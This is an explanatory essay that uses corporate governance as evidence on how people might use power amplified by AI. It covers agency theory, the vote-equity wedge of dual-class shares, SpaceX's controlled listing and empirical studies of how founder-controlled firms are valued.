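# Founder-controlled companies and entrenched executives as evidence on how people use AI-amplified power

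## What does the head of a company answer to, and why compare one with an autocrat?

Corporate governance is the system of laws, contracts and customs that determines who runs a company, for whose benefit, and who can correct or dismiss that person. Economists and lawyers have studied it for about a century, mainly to learn how investors can safely hand their money to managers. Their work is also relevant to AI, because some people expect advanced AI to give more power first to the heads of a few companies, and company history is one of the better records of how people behave when those around them cannot overrule them.

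### Owners, directors and managers

A company raises money by selling shares. Each share entitles its holder to part of the profits and usually to one vote. In a large company, shareholders elect a board of directors rather than run the company themselves. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. On paper, the chief executive answers to the board, which answers to the shareholders.

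Directors and senior managers also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to use their powers for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. In American law, its two main parts are the duty of loyalty, which forbids them to enrich themselves at the company's expense, and the duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding. Judges enforce loyalty much more strictly than care. Under the business judgment rule, they decline to second-guess a decision that directors with no personal stake made in good faith and on reasonable information, however badly it turned out. As a result, a chief executive who can lose in court for pocketing company money usually cannot lose for wasting ten times as much on a sincere bad idea.

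Executives answer to the board and the board answers to shareholders, but this accountability weakens when a company has many owners who each hold little. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means listed the largest shareholders of big American companies and found that the top managers often owned a trivial fraction. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, call the book the first serious scientific study of the subject. Berle and Means worried above all about managers diverting company assets to themselves. A manager who owns 1 per cent of a company and takes a dollar of its profits gains a dollar and loses a cent as a shareholder, and no ordinary pay package outweighs that incentive. They concluded that only the law could stop such diversion.

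Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gave the standard account of this conflict. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct, and the remaining loss from decisions that still differ from what the principal would want.

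Their central case is a founder who sells part of a firm. While he owns all of it, spending a dollar of the firm's money on a grander office costs him a dollar. After he sells shares and keeps a fraction α, it costs him only α dollars, though his tastes are the same. If he keeps 95 per cent, he spends on such comforts until the last dollar pleases him as much as 95 cents of his own money would. If he keeps 5 per cent, he spends until the last dollar pleases him only as much as 5 cents would.

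Investors anticipate this spending. Suppose the firm is worth V* with a sole owner, but only V′ once the founder keeps a share α and spends more on himself. Outsiders will pay (1 − α)V′ for their portion, so the founder's wealth after the sale is (1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′, and he bears the entire loss in value, V* − V′. If V* is $100 million and V′ is $90 million, a founder who sells half receives $45 million and keeps shares worth $45 million, which leaves him bearing the full $10 million loss. He therefore has a reason to accept auditors and loan conditions that limit his spending.

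This result is reassuring but limited. Jensen and Meckling assume that outside shares carry no votes, so shareholders in their model cannot dismiss the manager, and they left the value of the right to do so to a later paper. The discount also protects only people who buy shares and correctly predict the founder's conduct. Employees, customers and neighbours get no discount for what he may do to them.

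Ma and Shleifer sort the conflicts into low effort, perks, excessive growth, and self-dealing, where insiders take value from outside investors, for example by selling assets to the company at inflated prices. They think low effort and perks have become less serious problems, while excessive growth and self-dealing have become more important. Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for gains that go only to the controller, whether money, status or the pursuit of a personal project.

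Owning shares restrains some of this. Ma and Shleifer imagine a chief executive whose whole fortune is a 5 per cent stake in a $1 billion company and who is considering a $100 million project that will return nothing. The project would cost him $5 million, a tenth of his wealth, so he would go ahead only if the glory were worth more than that to him. But this restraint works only if he knows the project is worthless. If he believes in it, a large shareholding may even encourage him.

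### The checks on a head of a company

Outside the company's own hierarchy, several other groups can also get in an executive's way.

| Check | What it can do | Where it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder votes | Replace directors, refuse a merger | Small holders rarely organise; a founder with most of the votes decides the ballot |
| Directors | Dismiss the chief executive, refuse a plan | Many owe their seats to the person they oversee |
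| Courts | Award damages, block a deal that breaches fiduciary duty | Sincere bad decisions mostly escape |
| Takeovers | Let a buyer acquire control and install new managers | Legal defences; a founder who will not sell |
| Lenders and new investors | Attach conditions, withhold money | A company rich in cash does not need them |
| Customers | Buy elsewhere | Monopoly, or a high cost of switching |
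| Staff | Refuse, resign, report wrongdoing | The head can replace them, and deferred pay keeps many quiet |
| Regulators | Investigate, fine, prosecute | Slow procedures, and rules older than the product |

These checks are poor substitutes for one another because each addresses a different fault. Ma and Shleifer match the law to self-dealing, pay in shares to perks, and debt and takeovers to overexpansion, since a company that must repay lenders has less spare cash for its head to waste. Takeovers were once a real threat. In the 1980s, 143 of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) lost their independence, and managers elsewhere adopted devices to keep bidders out. By 1986 Jensen had come to think that boards and incentive pay often served the managers they were meant to discipline. He later argued that when investors overvalue a company, managers whose pay depends on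 the share price have a motive to make bad acquisitions and manipulate the accounts to keep the price up.

Entrenched executives are those whom shareholders and directors cannot remove, or can remove only with great difficulty. A hired manager can become entrenched because the company has many passive owners and strong defences against takeover. A founder can become entrenched by holding enough votes to decide any shareholder ballot, often through dual-class shares, which give some shares more votes than others. A hired manager may have little of his own money in the company, but a founder usually has a great deal, so the founder's financial interests are closer to those of other investors, even though those investors cannot overrule him.

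The company with scattered owners that Berle and Means described has never been universal. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* surveys the historical literature and concludes that American ownership is more varied than they implied, but that their picture is still the right reference point for the United States. Ma and Shleifer report that in most other countries with stock markets, controlling shareholders are the norm and self-dealing is the main danger. They quote the Belgian billionaire Albert Frère, who called a small minority shareholder a "small fool" and a big minority shareholder a "big fool".

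### Executives, princes and popes

An autocrat here means a ruler whom no other body can either remove or overrule. A founder with a majority of the votes may be impossible to remove, but a judge can still undo a deal he made between the company and himself, and the police can still arrest him. By this definition, hardly any head of a company is an autocrat, though some come close on a narrower range of questions (what to build, whom to promote, how much risk to take).

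The comparison dates from the start of the field. Berle and Means ended their book by claiming that the modern corporation could compete on equal terms with the state and might one day replace it as the dominant form of social organisation. In a passage that ProMarket reproduces, Berle likened the concentration of economic power to that of religious power in the medieval church. In *Power*, Bertrand Russell reports Berle and Means's view that executives resemble princes and popes, and that Alexander the Great is a better guide to executives' motives than Adam Smith's merchants.

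Scholars then dropped the comparison, as *From Pluralism to Individualism* (Tsuk, 2005) recounts. Berle and Means had argued that those who hold corporate power should use it for the community, under limits like those on governments. After the Second World War, lawyers turned to the rights of individuals. Economists later described the company as a bundle of private contracts and expected markets to prevent abuses. By the 1980s, most corporate lawyers read Berle and Means's book as a study of losses to investors. That history shaped the evidence. Researchers have measured with great care what unchecked executives cost shareholders, but have studied their effects on everyone else much less.

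Companies also differ from states in how far they can force people to act. Berle (1967), in *Economic Power in the United States*, defined power as the capacity to make others act against their will or preference. An employee can usually resign and a customer can usually shop elsewhere, while leaving a dictatorship may be impossible or may mean losing everything.

### The worry about people with powerful AI

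Most work on AI safety is about whether machines will do what people intend. In two short posts on 13 and 16 December 2018, Wei Dai, a writer on the subject, raised a worry about what happens if they do. The posts are now the first entries in *Human-AI Safety*, the online forum LessWrong's index of writing on the theme.

A machine-learning system can behave well in the situations it was trained on and badly outside them, and Dai suspected that people have the same weakness. Human values took shape in ordinary life, where others push back and change is slow. An AI could give a person so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up, and their values might then yield essentially random answers. The AI might also present options too tempting to resist, or arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, and rivals could use their own AIs to manipulate that person. Making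 the AI obedient would not protect against this, because it would carry out the person's bad judgements.

One reader replied that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Dai agreed that gut feeling and deliberate reasoning check each other, but pointed out that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want. Neither offered much evidence about people who hold power, and company history might partly fill that gap.

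*Alignment Is Not All You Need* makes the related argument that even if AI reliably follows its operators' intentions, whoever controls the most capable systems would control most of the world's productive capacity. An AI-empowered principal is a person or small group whose instructions powerful AI systems carry out. In agency theory, the head of a company is usually the shareholders' agent, but would be the principal of an AI workforce. Jensen and Meckling observe that a manager must win the cooperation of subordinates whom he cannot perfectly control, and who divert some of the company's resources to their own ends. This is a cost to the company, but it also limits the manager, and obedient AI systems could loosen that limit.

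### What companies can and cannot show

Company heads are easier to study than dictators, who are few and secretive and whose countries differ in too many ways for easy comparison. There are thousands of listed companies, with audited accounts and share prices that change daily, and researchers can often find out who holds the votes, how long an executive has served and what he paid for acquisitions. Changes in the law sometimes create something close to an experiment. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Most of the affected companies had not asked for these laws, so economists could compare executives before and after the threat of takeover receded.

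Ma and Shleifer describe a 1988 study of large American companies in which Morck, Shleifer and Vishny compared managers' shareholdings with Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost or book value of its assets. Over much of the range of ownership, companies whose managers owned more had a higher Q. At very high levels, where outsiders could no longer challenge the people in charge, Q appeared to fall again.

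That pattern does not prove that control caused the fall. Founders who keep control are often those whose companies did well, and boards give the most latitude to executives they already trust. Market value is also a poor measure of conduct, because cheating customers can raise it. Misconduct appears in the data only after someone detects it.

The most serious limit of the comparison is scale. Even the least constrained executives were subject to the law and depended on staff who could leave, so any conclusion about someone with far more power extrapolates beyond the evidence. Dai's point was that human judgement may fail outside its familiar range. Bad behaviour among loosely checked executives would therefore be a warning about people whose power AI amplifies, but good behaviour would be much less reassuring.

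### Three explanations, and what happens to a decent person

Suppose executives whom nobody can overrule do behave worse. What that implies for handing great power to a decent person depends on why.

One explanation for bad conduct by people in power is selection. People who gain power usually wanted it, and ambition or ruthlessness may have helped them get it. If selection is the full explanation, power is safe with a decent person who did not compete for it. Researchers should then find the bad traits before the appointment, and better conduct among people who gained control by accident, such as some heirs. It would still be hard to identify a decent person in advance, because every candidate has reason to appear decent.

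A second possibility is that executives change while in office. Subordinates flatter them and stop passing on bad news, and each success seems to confirm their judgement. A decent person would start well and get worse, so choosing carefully at the outset would only delay the decline. If so, the same person should behave differently after years in charge, or after a large increase in power.

The third is removal of restraint, where the person stays the same but no longer faces consequences. Jensen and Meckling's founder is a pure case, because he wanted the grand office all along. The outcome depends on why someone behaved well before. If fear of creditors, colleagues or courts kept them in line, their conduct would slip soon after the check was removed and recover if it came back. If they would have behaved well unwatched, power would not make them behave worse, and might let them do some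 good that cautious shareholders would have stopped.

Dai's own worry does not fit neatly under any of these. He worries that a powerful person could make sincere mistakes from the first day, because nothing in their experience prepared them for the choices they faced. Such a person need not have been bad to begin with, corrupted by office, or secretly waiting for the chance.

The three explanations are hard to tell apart. A founder who insists on extra votes before selling shares removes a restraint, but his insistence may also reflect his character. An executive who gets worse over a decade may have changed, or he may have spent the decade filling the board with friends. Comparing companies with strong and weak checks at a single date cannot settle the matter, because all three explanations predict the same difference between them. Studies that follow the same executive while the checks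 around him change come closer to separating the explanations.

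## How can a founder keep control of a company that others mostly own?

A fast-growing company usually issues new shares to raise money, pay staff and buy other companies, and each new share reduces the founder's percentage. If every share carries one vote, a founder whose stake falls below half can be outvoted. Founders who want the money without that risk can keep shares that carry more votes than the ones they sell to the public.

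### The arithmetic of extra votes

Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of a company's shares, and each of those shares carries k votes while every other share carries one. The founder casts ks votes against 1 − s for everyone else, and so has a majority when ks > 1 − s, or s > 1/(1 + k). With ten votes per founder share, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. A founder who holds 10 ten-vote shares while the public holds 90 ordinary ones has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6 per cent, but receives only 10 per cent of the profits. The gap between these two percentages is called the wedge.

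A founder can also keep control while the company sells many more shares. If he holds 20 of its 100 shares and each of his carries ten votes, he has 200 votes against the public's 80. The company could issue another 119 one-vote shares, more than doubling the total, and he would still have a majority.

The ratio can go higher than ten. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) point out in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* that a company can attach every vote to the controller's shares, so he can keep control with any stake, however small. Their chapter also describes two ways to keep control with a small stake using ordinary one-vote shares, both more familiar in Asia and Europe than in the United States. In a pyramid, the controller owns half of a company that owns half of another, and so on. With three levels, he controls the bottom company but has a claim on only 12.5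 per cent of its profits (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). In a cross-holding, companies own shares in each other. If two companies each hold 45 per cent of the other and the controller holds 6 per cent of each, he controls 51 per cent of the votes in both but has a claim on only 6/55, or about 11 per cent, of their profits.

Families have run large parts of national economies this way. Around 1990, the Swedish Wallenberg group's main holding company had about 95 per cent of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux but less than 7 per cent of its equity.

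### What the wedge does to a controller's choices

In Jensen and Meckling's model, a founder overspends on his office because outside shareholders pay part of the bill. Bebchuk and his co-authors applied the same reasoning to a controller whom nobody can remove and who may own only a tiny stake.

Suppose he must choose between two plans. Plan Y is worth more in total, but plan X gives him more private benefits of control. Write V for the total value of a plan, B for the part that only the controller enjoys, and a for his share of the equity. From either plan he receives all of B and a fraction a of the remainder, so he prefers X when

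a(V_X − B_X) + B_X > a(V_Y − B_Y) + B_Y.

Collecting terms, and writing ΔB for the extra private benefit B_X − B_Y, gives

V_Y − V_X < ((1 − a)/a) × ΔB.

The left side is the value lost by choosing the worse plan, and the right side is the most the controller will tolerate losing. A controller with half the equity will accept up to one dollar of lost value for each extra dollar of private benefit, and one with a tenth will accept up to nine. Suppose the extra private benefit is a modest 3 per cent of plan X's value. The half-owner rejects plan Y only if it is less than 3 per cent better than X, while the ten-per-cent owner rejects it even if it is 26 per cent better.

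At the smallest stake that still gives a founder a majority of the votes, 1/(1 + k), the multiplier (1 − a)/a equals k, the number of votes per founder share. A founder at that threshold could therefore be willing to waste k dollars for each dollar of private benefit.

| Votes per founder share | Smallest stake that gives a majority | Most value lost per $1 of private benefit, at that stake |
|---|---|---|
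| 1 | 50% | $1 |
| 2 | 33.3% | $2 |
| 5 | 16.7% | $5 |
| 10 | 9.1% | $10 |
| 20 | 4.8% | $20 |

The same reasoning explains why such a controller is slow to sell anything. Suppose a division is worth $100 million, including $5 million that is the controller's private enjoyment of running it. He will sell for anything above $105 million if he owns half the equity, but will hold out for $145 million if he owns a tenth, because he then gets only a tenth of the price and still loses all the enjoyment.

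Bebchuk and his co-authors acknowledge that losses will rise this steeply only if nothing besides ownership and private benefits restrains the controller, and courts, reputation and the need to raise more money may all do so. Their formula shows how much waste a controller will accept for a given private gain, but not how much private gain is available. It assumes that the controller knows what each plan is worth, so it doesn't cover a founder who is sincerely wrong. It also counts only value to shareholders, so a plan that harms customers or the public can look efficient.

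In theory, a wedge between voting rights and ownership can also make control easier to transfer. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reviews models in which a more capable buyer wants to take over. In a one-share-one-vote company, the incumbent has to sell a large block of shares along with control. She knows more than the buyer about what those shares are worth, and may hold out for too high a price. If a few high-vote shares carry control, she has to sell fewer shares, which reduces this problem. The argument is sound on its own terms, but in its simplest form it assumes that the incumbent has no private benefits to protect, so it applies less clearly to a founder who values running the company for its own sake.

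### Keeping bidders out

Before dual-class shares became popular, the usual takeover defences protected hired managers. One is the poison pill, which deters anyone from buying more than a set portion of a company, often between 10 and 20 per cent. If someone does, every other shareholder may buy new shares at a steep discount. For example, if a bidder owns 20 of 100 shares and the other shareholders buy one new share for each of the 80 they hold, the bidder's stake falls to 20 of 180 shares, or about 11 per cent. A board can usually adopt a pill without asking shareholders, and can also cancel it, so a determined bidder tries to replace the board.

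A staggered board slows that down. Directors serve three-year terms and only a third of them face election each year, so a challenger has to win at two successive annual meetings to get a majority. A bidder who faces both devices must keep an offer open for more than a year while the target's managers look for ways to escape it. It is disputed whether companies with staggered boards do worse.

Big investment funds and the firms that advise them on voting disliked both devices, and many established companies gave them up under pressure. Adams and Ferreira report Libson and Hannes's argument that founders turned to dual-class shares as a replacement. A founder writes the extra votes into the charter before the public owns any shares, and afterwards nobody can take them away without his consent.

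The main concession that investors ask for is a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a fixed period or on an event such as the founder's death or retirement. Many charters have a weaker rule that converts a high-vote share into an ordinary one when its owner sells it. This rule can increase a founder's control, because if other insiders sell and he does not, they lose votes and his percentage of the total rises.

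### SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over his AI company xAI in February 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq in June. Adams and Ferreira call the listing the largest initial public offering (first sale of shares to the public) on record, raising more than $85 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk and a small group of insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten.

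Published figures for Musk's share of the votes disagree, mostly because they describe different moments. Press reports gave 79 per cent before SpaceX published its plans. investingLive (2026) took 85.1 per cent from the first public filing of 20 May, a figure that describes his position before the company issued new shares. The cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 3 June, puts him at 82.4 per cent after the offering, or 82.3 per cent if the banks used their option to buy extra shares, which they later did. The final prospectus of 12 June has the same two figures, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), a blogger's guide to the filing. Musk holds about 42 per cent of the equity, so the wedge between his votes and his equity is about 40 points.

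At 42 per cent, the multiplier in the formula is about 1.4. By that measure, Musk's financial incentives are close to those of a 50 per cent owner, and much better aligned with other shareholders' than those of a founder with 10 per cent would be. SpaceX is unusual in how hard its rules make it to remove him.

Only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman, Wang and Binnie of Reuters reported in April from an excerpt of the draft filing. The directors therefore cannot dismiss him, and he holds nearly all of the Class B shares himself. Molla's *SpaceX filings reportedly show no one can fire Elon Musk* notes that at most listed companies, including those with a controlling founder, the board can dismiss the chief executive. A founder with a majority of the votes could then replace the directors who did it, but he would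 have to do so in public, after the fact, and perhaps in front of a judge.

Another rule makes the total vote count almost irrelevant to control of the board. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51 per cent of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from an association of American pension funds and other large investors, points out this rule and its lack of a time limit. Musk therefore needs only a majority of Class B to choose most of the board. He held 93.6 per cent of Class B when the company filed in May, and the shares lose their extra votes when sold. On those figures, he could sell more than nine-tenths of his Class B shares and still outvote the other Class B holders, assuming they kept theirs. His equity, including his Class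 A shares, could then be as low as about 8 per cent, and the multiplier would rise from 1.4 to about 11. Nothing suggests that he plans to do this.

His voting power may also grow. In January 2026, the SpaceX board reportedly approved an award of up to 200 million more Class B shares, which he would receive if the company reaches a valuation of $7.5 trillion and establishes a colony of a million people on Mars.

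Nasdaq treats SpaceX as a "controlled company" because one person holds more than half the votes. This exempts SpaceX from having a majority of independent directors and fully independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. SpaceX has said it intends to use these exemptions. Nasdaq's reasoning is that independent directors protect scattered shareholders from managers, and a controlling owner can protect his own interests. That makes sense for the owner but does little to protect the other shareholders from him.

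The council's letter describes other provisions in the June filing that affect what shareholders can do if they feel cheated:

- They must take nearly all disputes, including claims under federal securities law, to the Texas Business Court or, failing that, to private arbitration.
- They give up jury trials and may not sue as a group. A group suit lets thousands of people with small losses share one set of lawyers, and without it most would find a claim too expensive to pursue.
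- They need at least 3 per cent of the stock to bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors or officers on the company's behalf. At the listing valuation, 3 per cent is about $53 billion.
- They need 3 per cent of the voting shares, held for six months, to put a proposal on the ballot, and must also solicit the holders of 67 per cent of the votes.

The charter would also release Musk from part of the ordinary duty of loyalty. It would give up the company's claim to certain business opportunities that come his way and leave him free to compete with it. This matters because he runs several companies that deal with one another. When SpaceX bought xAI, he controlled both buyer and seller. Someone in that position can gain from a price that favours whichever company he owns more of, which is a standard example of a private benefit. The public officials who objected to SpaceX's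 rules complained that such transactions had not gone through the independent committee review normally expected at listed companies, but they did not claim that the price was unfair.

Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) wrote to SpaceX on 13 May, a week before the filing became public, on behalf of public pension funds in New York and California with more than $1 trillion between them. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, they asked for one share, one vote, or failing that a sunset within seven years. They also asked for a majority-independent board, a separate chairman, no compulsory arbitration, no 3 per cent rule for lawsuits, and a vote of the other shareholders on large deals with Musk's other companies. The filing of 20 May confirmed the controlled-company status they had predicted and the rule on Musk's removal (Fortune, 2026). The council made many of the same requests in a letter of 9 June,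 but the company still went to market with two classes of stock and Musk's majority intact.

The pension funds had a particular grievance because much of their money tracks stock-market indices, so they have to own SpaceX once it enters an index. Jensen and Meckling's result, that a founder pays for his own privileges because buyers mark down the price, depends on buyers being able to decline the shares. An index fund cannot, although it does benefit from any discount that other buyers have already forced.

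A serious argument for founder control is that original ideas often look foolish for years, and shareholders who can dismiss a founder may do so just before the idea pays off. Adams and Ferreira take this argument seriously and think researchers have paid too little attention to founders' visions, but they note that a rule protecting founders who are right also protects those who are wrong. Musk has made his own version of the argument about Tesla, the carmaker he runs, although it has only one class of shares. "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted", he told investors in 2025, blaming the firms that advise funds how to vote. He treats the robot army as a reason why nobody should be able to replace him, though most people would see it as a reason for more checks on whoever commands it. A founder who distrusts his possible successors could understandably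 reach Musk's view, but a founder who simply wanted to stay would make the same argument, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive is behind it.

### Choosing the judge

An American company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs the duties of its directors and controllers. Most large companies have long chosen Delaware, where specialist judges developed fairly strict rules for deals between a company and its controller. The controller had to prove that the price and the process were fair. If either an independent committee or a majority of the other shareholders had approved the deal, the shareholder who was suing had to prove that it was unfair. Courts skipped the fairness review only if both had approved.

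In the best-known test, *Tornetta v. Musk*, a Delaware judge cancelled the share award that Tesla had granted Musk in 2018. She found that he had controlled a board that was not independent and that the process behind the award was unfair. On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award, ruling that cancelling all of it was the wrong remedy. The justices did not decide whether her findings were right, and noted that they disagreed on that question. By then Tesla had reincorporated in Texas, as SpaceX had in February 2024.

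Delaware's legislature responded to the threat of more departures with amendments in March 2025. They let a controller protect most deals with either the committee's approval or the other shareholders' vote, and require both only when he is buying out the public. They also narrowed the definition of a controller. A shareholder with neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now counts as one only if he holds at least a third of the votes and has power over management. Musk had about 22 per cent of Tesla in 2018, so he would not have been a controller under the new definition. A shareholder of Clearway Energy, a power company, challenged the amendments as a breach of the state's constitution, and the case reached the Delaware Supreme Court in 2025.

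Texas went further in 2025 by allowing listed companies to adopt the 3 per cent threshold for derivative suits. Directors of Texas companies still owe a duty of loyalty, but the duty has little force if no shareholders hold enough stock to sue. Regulators and prosecutors can still act, since a company's bylaws do not bind them. But they police fraud and disclosure, and can do little about a properly disclosed deal even if it is unfair.

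A founder with enough votes has a good deal of influence over the legal check on his power as well as over shareholder elections. Moving a company to another state, which changes the corporate law that governs it, usually takes a shareholder vote, and he can decide that vote too. Adams and Ferreira cite a warning from the legal scholars Bebchuk and Kastiel that the risk of controllers enriching themselves will grow as these constraints loosen.

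### How common this has become

Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, finds that 1 of 71 new American listings had dual-class shares in 1980, and that the proportion stayed below 12 per cent in every year until 2002. It was 33 per cent in 2021 (103 of 311) and 41 per cent in 2025 (37 of 90). Among technology companies in 2025, it was 15 of 31. The recent technology figures rest on small numbers (the 50 per cent for 2022 is three companies out of six), but the rise since the mid-2010s is too large and sustained to be noise. Adams and Ferreira, who leave out some unusual corporate structures, get a lower figure of about 35 per cent for 2025, up from roughly 10 per cent in 2000.

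These proportions cover only new listings, and most companies already on the exchanges still have one class of stock. Not every dual-class company has a founder in charge. When the restaurant chain Chipotle went public, for example, McDonald's controlled it. But founders account for much of the growth in dual-class listings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) reports that the proportion of dual-class companies controlled by a founder doubled between 1994–2005 and 2006–2019. In Adams and Ferreira's data, the recent dual-class listings are largely venture-backed technology companies with a founder still in charge.

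They found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer than those elsewhere. Founders with extra votes may be leaving when they should, or they may be handing the chief executive's job to someone else and keeping the votes. Tenure figures would look the same in either case.

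## Are founder-controlled companies worth less?

A founder who keeps the votes after selling most of the shares has, in theory, more reason to waste other people's money. If founders often did so, investors would pay less for their companies than for similar ones with one vote per share. Economists have looked for this discount for decades, usually by comparing Tobin's Q (market value relative to assets). Some studies found a discount and others a premium. Adams and Ferreira reviewed the evidence in 2008 and again in 2026, and judged it inconclusive both times. But the more recent studies explain much of the disagreement by following companies as they age.

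### Votes and equity

In most companies, an executive's claim on profits and voting power rise together, so researchers cannot tell which one affects the company's value, but dual-class shares separate the two.

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2004), in *Incentives vs. Control*, collected the holdings of directors and senior managers at American dual-class companies between 1994 and 2001. Q rose with these insiders' share of the equity until that share reached about a third, and fell as their share of the votes rose to about 45 per cent. Sales growth, capital spending, and combined spending on research and advertising followed the same pattern. The economists concluded that insiders with many votes invest too little. In the private-benefit formula, by contrast, the controller spends too much on what he enjoys.

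The final version, published in 2010, found weaker evidence that insiders' voting power lowers a company's value. Companies do not get their share structures at random, so the authors looked for traits that make dual-class shares more likely but do not otherwise affect value, such as being named after a person. When they used these traits to isolate the effect of share structure, the negative effect of voting power largely lost its statistical significance, while the positive effect of equity ownership mostly kept it. Adams and Ferreira doubt the method because a company named after a person often still has a founder or his family around, who may affect its value directly.

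Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) asked how outside shareholders lose money. They studied 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003, whose insiders held on average 67 per cent of the votes and 39 per cent of the equity. They measured the gap as a ratio of votes to equity. Adams and Ferreira report that as the ratio rose:

- investors put a lower value on each extra dollar of cash the company held;
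- the chief executive's pay rose;
- the company's shares reacted worse to its acquisitions, and it was less likely to withdraw from a deal that investors disliked;
- large capital projects added less to shareholder value.

All four effects were larger where insiders had a majority of the votes. But the ratio of votes to equity depends on ownership as well as power. A founder with 60 per cent of the votes and 40 per cent of the equity has a ratio of 1.5. If he sells half his equity and keeps all his votes, the ratio doubles to 3, although he has no more power. The four effects may therefore come from insiders' smaller stakes. The analysis also did not test whether companies with wide gaps were worse run for some other reason. These studies are better evidence of harm from small stakes than of harm from extra votes.

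### A premium that fades

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022 working paper, published in a journal in 2024) followed 8,277 American companies that went public between 1980 and 2019, of which 695 had dual-class shares. The dual-class companies tended to be larger and older at listing than the others and to work in different industries, so a simple comparison would mislead. The study therefore paired 563 of them with companies that had one vote per share, were in the same industry, had listed within two years of them and had between half and twice their assets. Where several companies qualified, it used the one with the closest profitability.

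| Year-end after listing | Average Q, dual-class | Average Q, matched one-vote | Dual-class companies left in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.20 | 2.81 | 559 |
| 3rd | 2.40 | 2.22 | 467 |
| 5th | 2.10 | 2.10 | 341 |
| 7th | 1.76 | 2.06 | 255 |
| 8th | 1.69 | 1.97 | 224 |

The dual-class companies started with a premium of about 14 per cent, lost it by the fifth year and traded at a discount from the seventh. Adjusted for size, profitability, debt and similar differences, the discount from the ninth year on was 0.23 of Q, or about 12 per cent of the value of a comparable one-vote company. The timing is approximate, because in two of the three robustness checks the discount appeared only in the ninth year or later. Without matching, dual-class companies had no premium at any age, which may be why earlier studies reported only a discount.

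Companies lost more value when their wedge had widened. Insiders' average stake fell from 43.8 per cent of the equity at listing to 35 per cent about four years later, and the average wedge grew from 14.7 points to 22.7 after eight years. By the seventh and eighth years, companies whose wedge had widened since listing had lost about 0.5 of Q relative to one-vote companies. Companies whose wedge had not widened had lost about 0.2, which could have been chance.

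Cremers and colleagues use Google to show how the wedge between founders' votes and their equity can widen. In 2005 Larry Page and Sergey Brin had 55.6 per cent of the votes and 26.3 per cent of the equity. By early 2014 they had sold 26 million of their ten-vote shares, which become one-vote shares when sold. On their own, those sales would have cut the founders' votes to 43.5 per cent. But other holders sold 33 million ten-vote shares, so Page and Brin still had 55.7 per cent of the votes, with 13.9 per cent of the equity. Google then issued a third class of shares with no votes, so it could sell more equity without reducing their control. In 2018 they had 51.1 per cent of the votes and 11.3 per cent of the equity. In the private-benefit formula, the most value they would sacrifice for a dollar of private benefit rose from $2.80 in 2005 to nearly $8 in 2018. Google's shareholders prospered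 throughout those years, so a company can do well while its wedge widens.

### Companies that switch

Even well-matched comparisons of dual-class companies with others can't rule out that the two groups differed from the start. Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, instead studied companies that changed their share structure after listing. Their American data cover 1971 to 2022 and include 1,151 companies that had dual-class shares at some point.

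They begin with a model in which a founder decides at the start how much effort x to put into work that is useful only inside his own company. Cash flow at time t is then x·e^(gt), where g is its growth rate. Each year he diverts a fraction of it to himself, and that fraction grows as he becomes entrenched:

b(t) = φ(1 − e^(−τt)).

The amount a founder can divert starts at zero and rises towards a ceiling φ at a speed set by τ. If each share carries one vote, shareholders will dismiss him once he has made the effort, because his replacement would divert nothing. He foresees this and works less. If he has permanent control, he works harder because he expects to be able to divert money later, so his private benefits serve as deferred pay.

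The controlled company pays higher dividends than the one-vote company as long as (1 − b(t)) × x_dual > x_single. If control makes the founder put in 20 per cent more effort, shareholders receive more each year until he diverts about 17 per cent of the cash flow (1 − 1/1.2). The share price falls below the one-vote company's sooner, because investors anticipate the years when he takes more. So a controlled company should start with a premium that later becomes a discount, provided the ceiling φ is neither very low nor very high.

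To test this, Kim and colleagues compared 186 companies that adopted dual-class shares with companies that kept one class over the same years. The two groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, but in the year of the switch the adopters' Q rose by 0.21 relative to the others. It stayed higher for about five years, and the gap had essentially disappeared after ten. Kim and colleagues also counted citations to the adopters' patents, their proxy for the founder's effort. These rose and stayed up, mainly because companies without cited patents began to produce some. The gains in Q were concentrated in industries with specialised equipment and workers, where a founder's effort is hardest to use elsewhere.

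Investors reacted in a similar way when companies announced a switch to dual-class shares. Companies that had been public for 12 years or less gained 2.9 per cent over the week around the announcement. For older companies the reaction was 3.5 points lower, or about −0.6 per cent.

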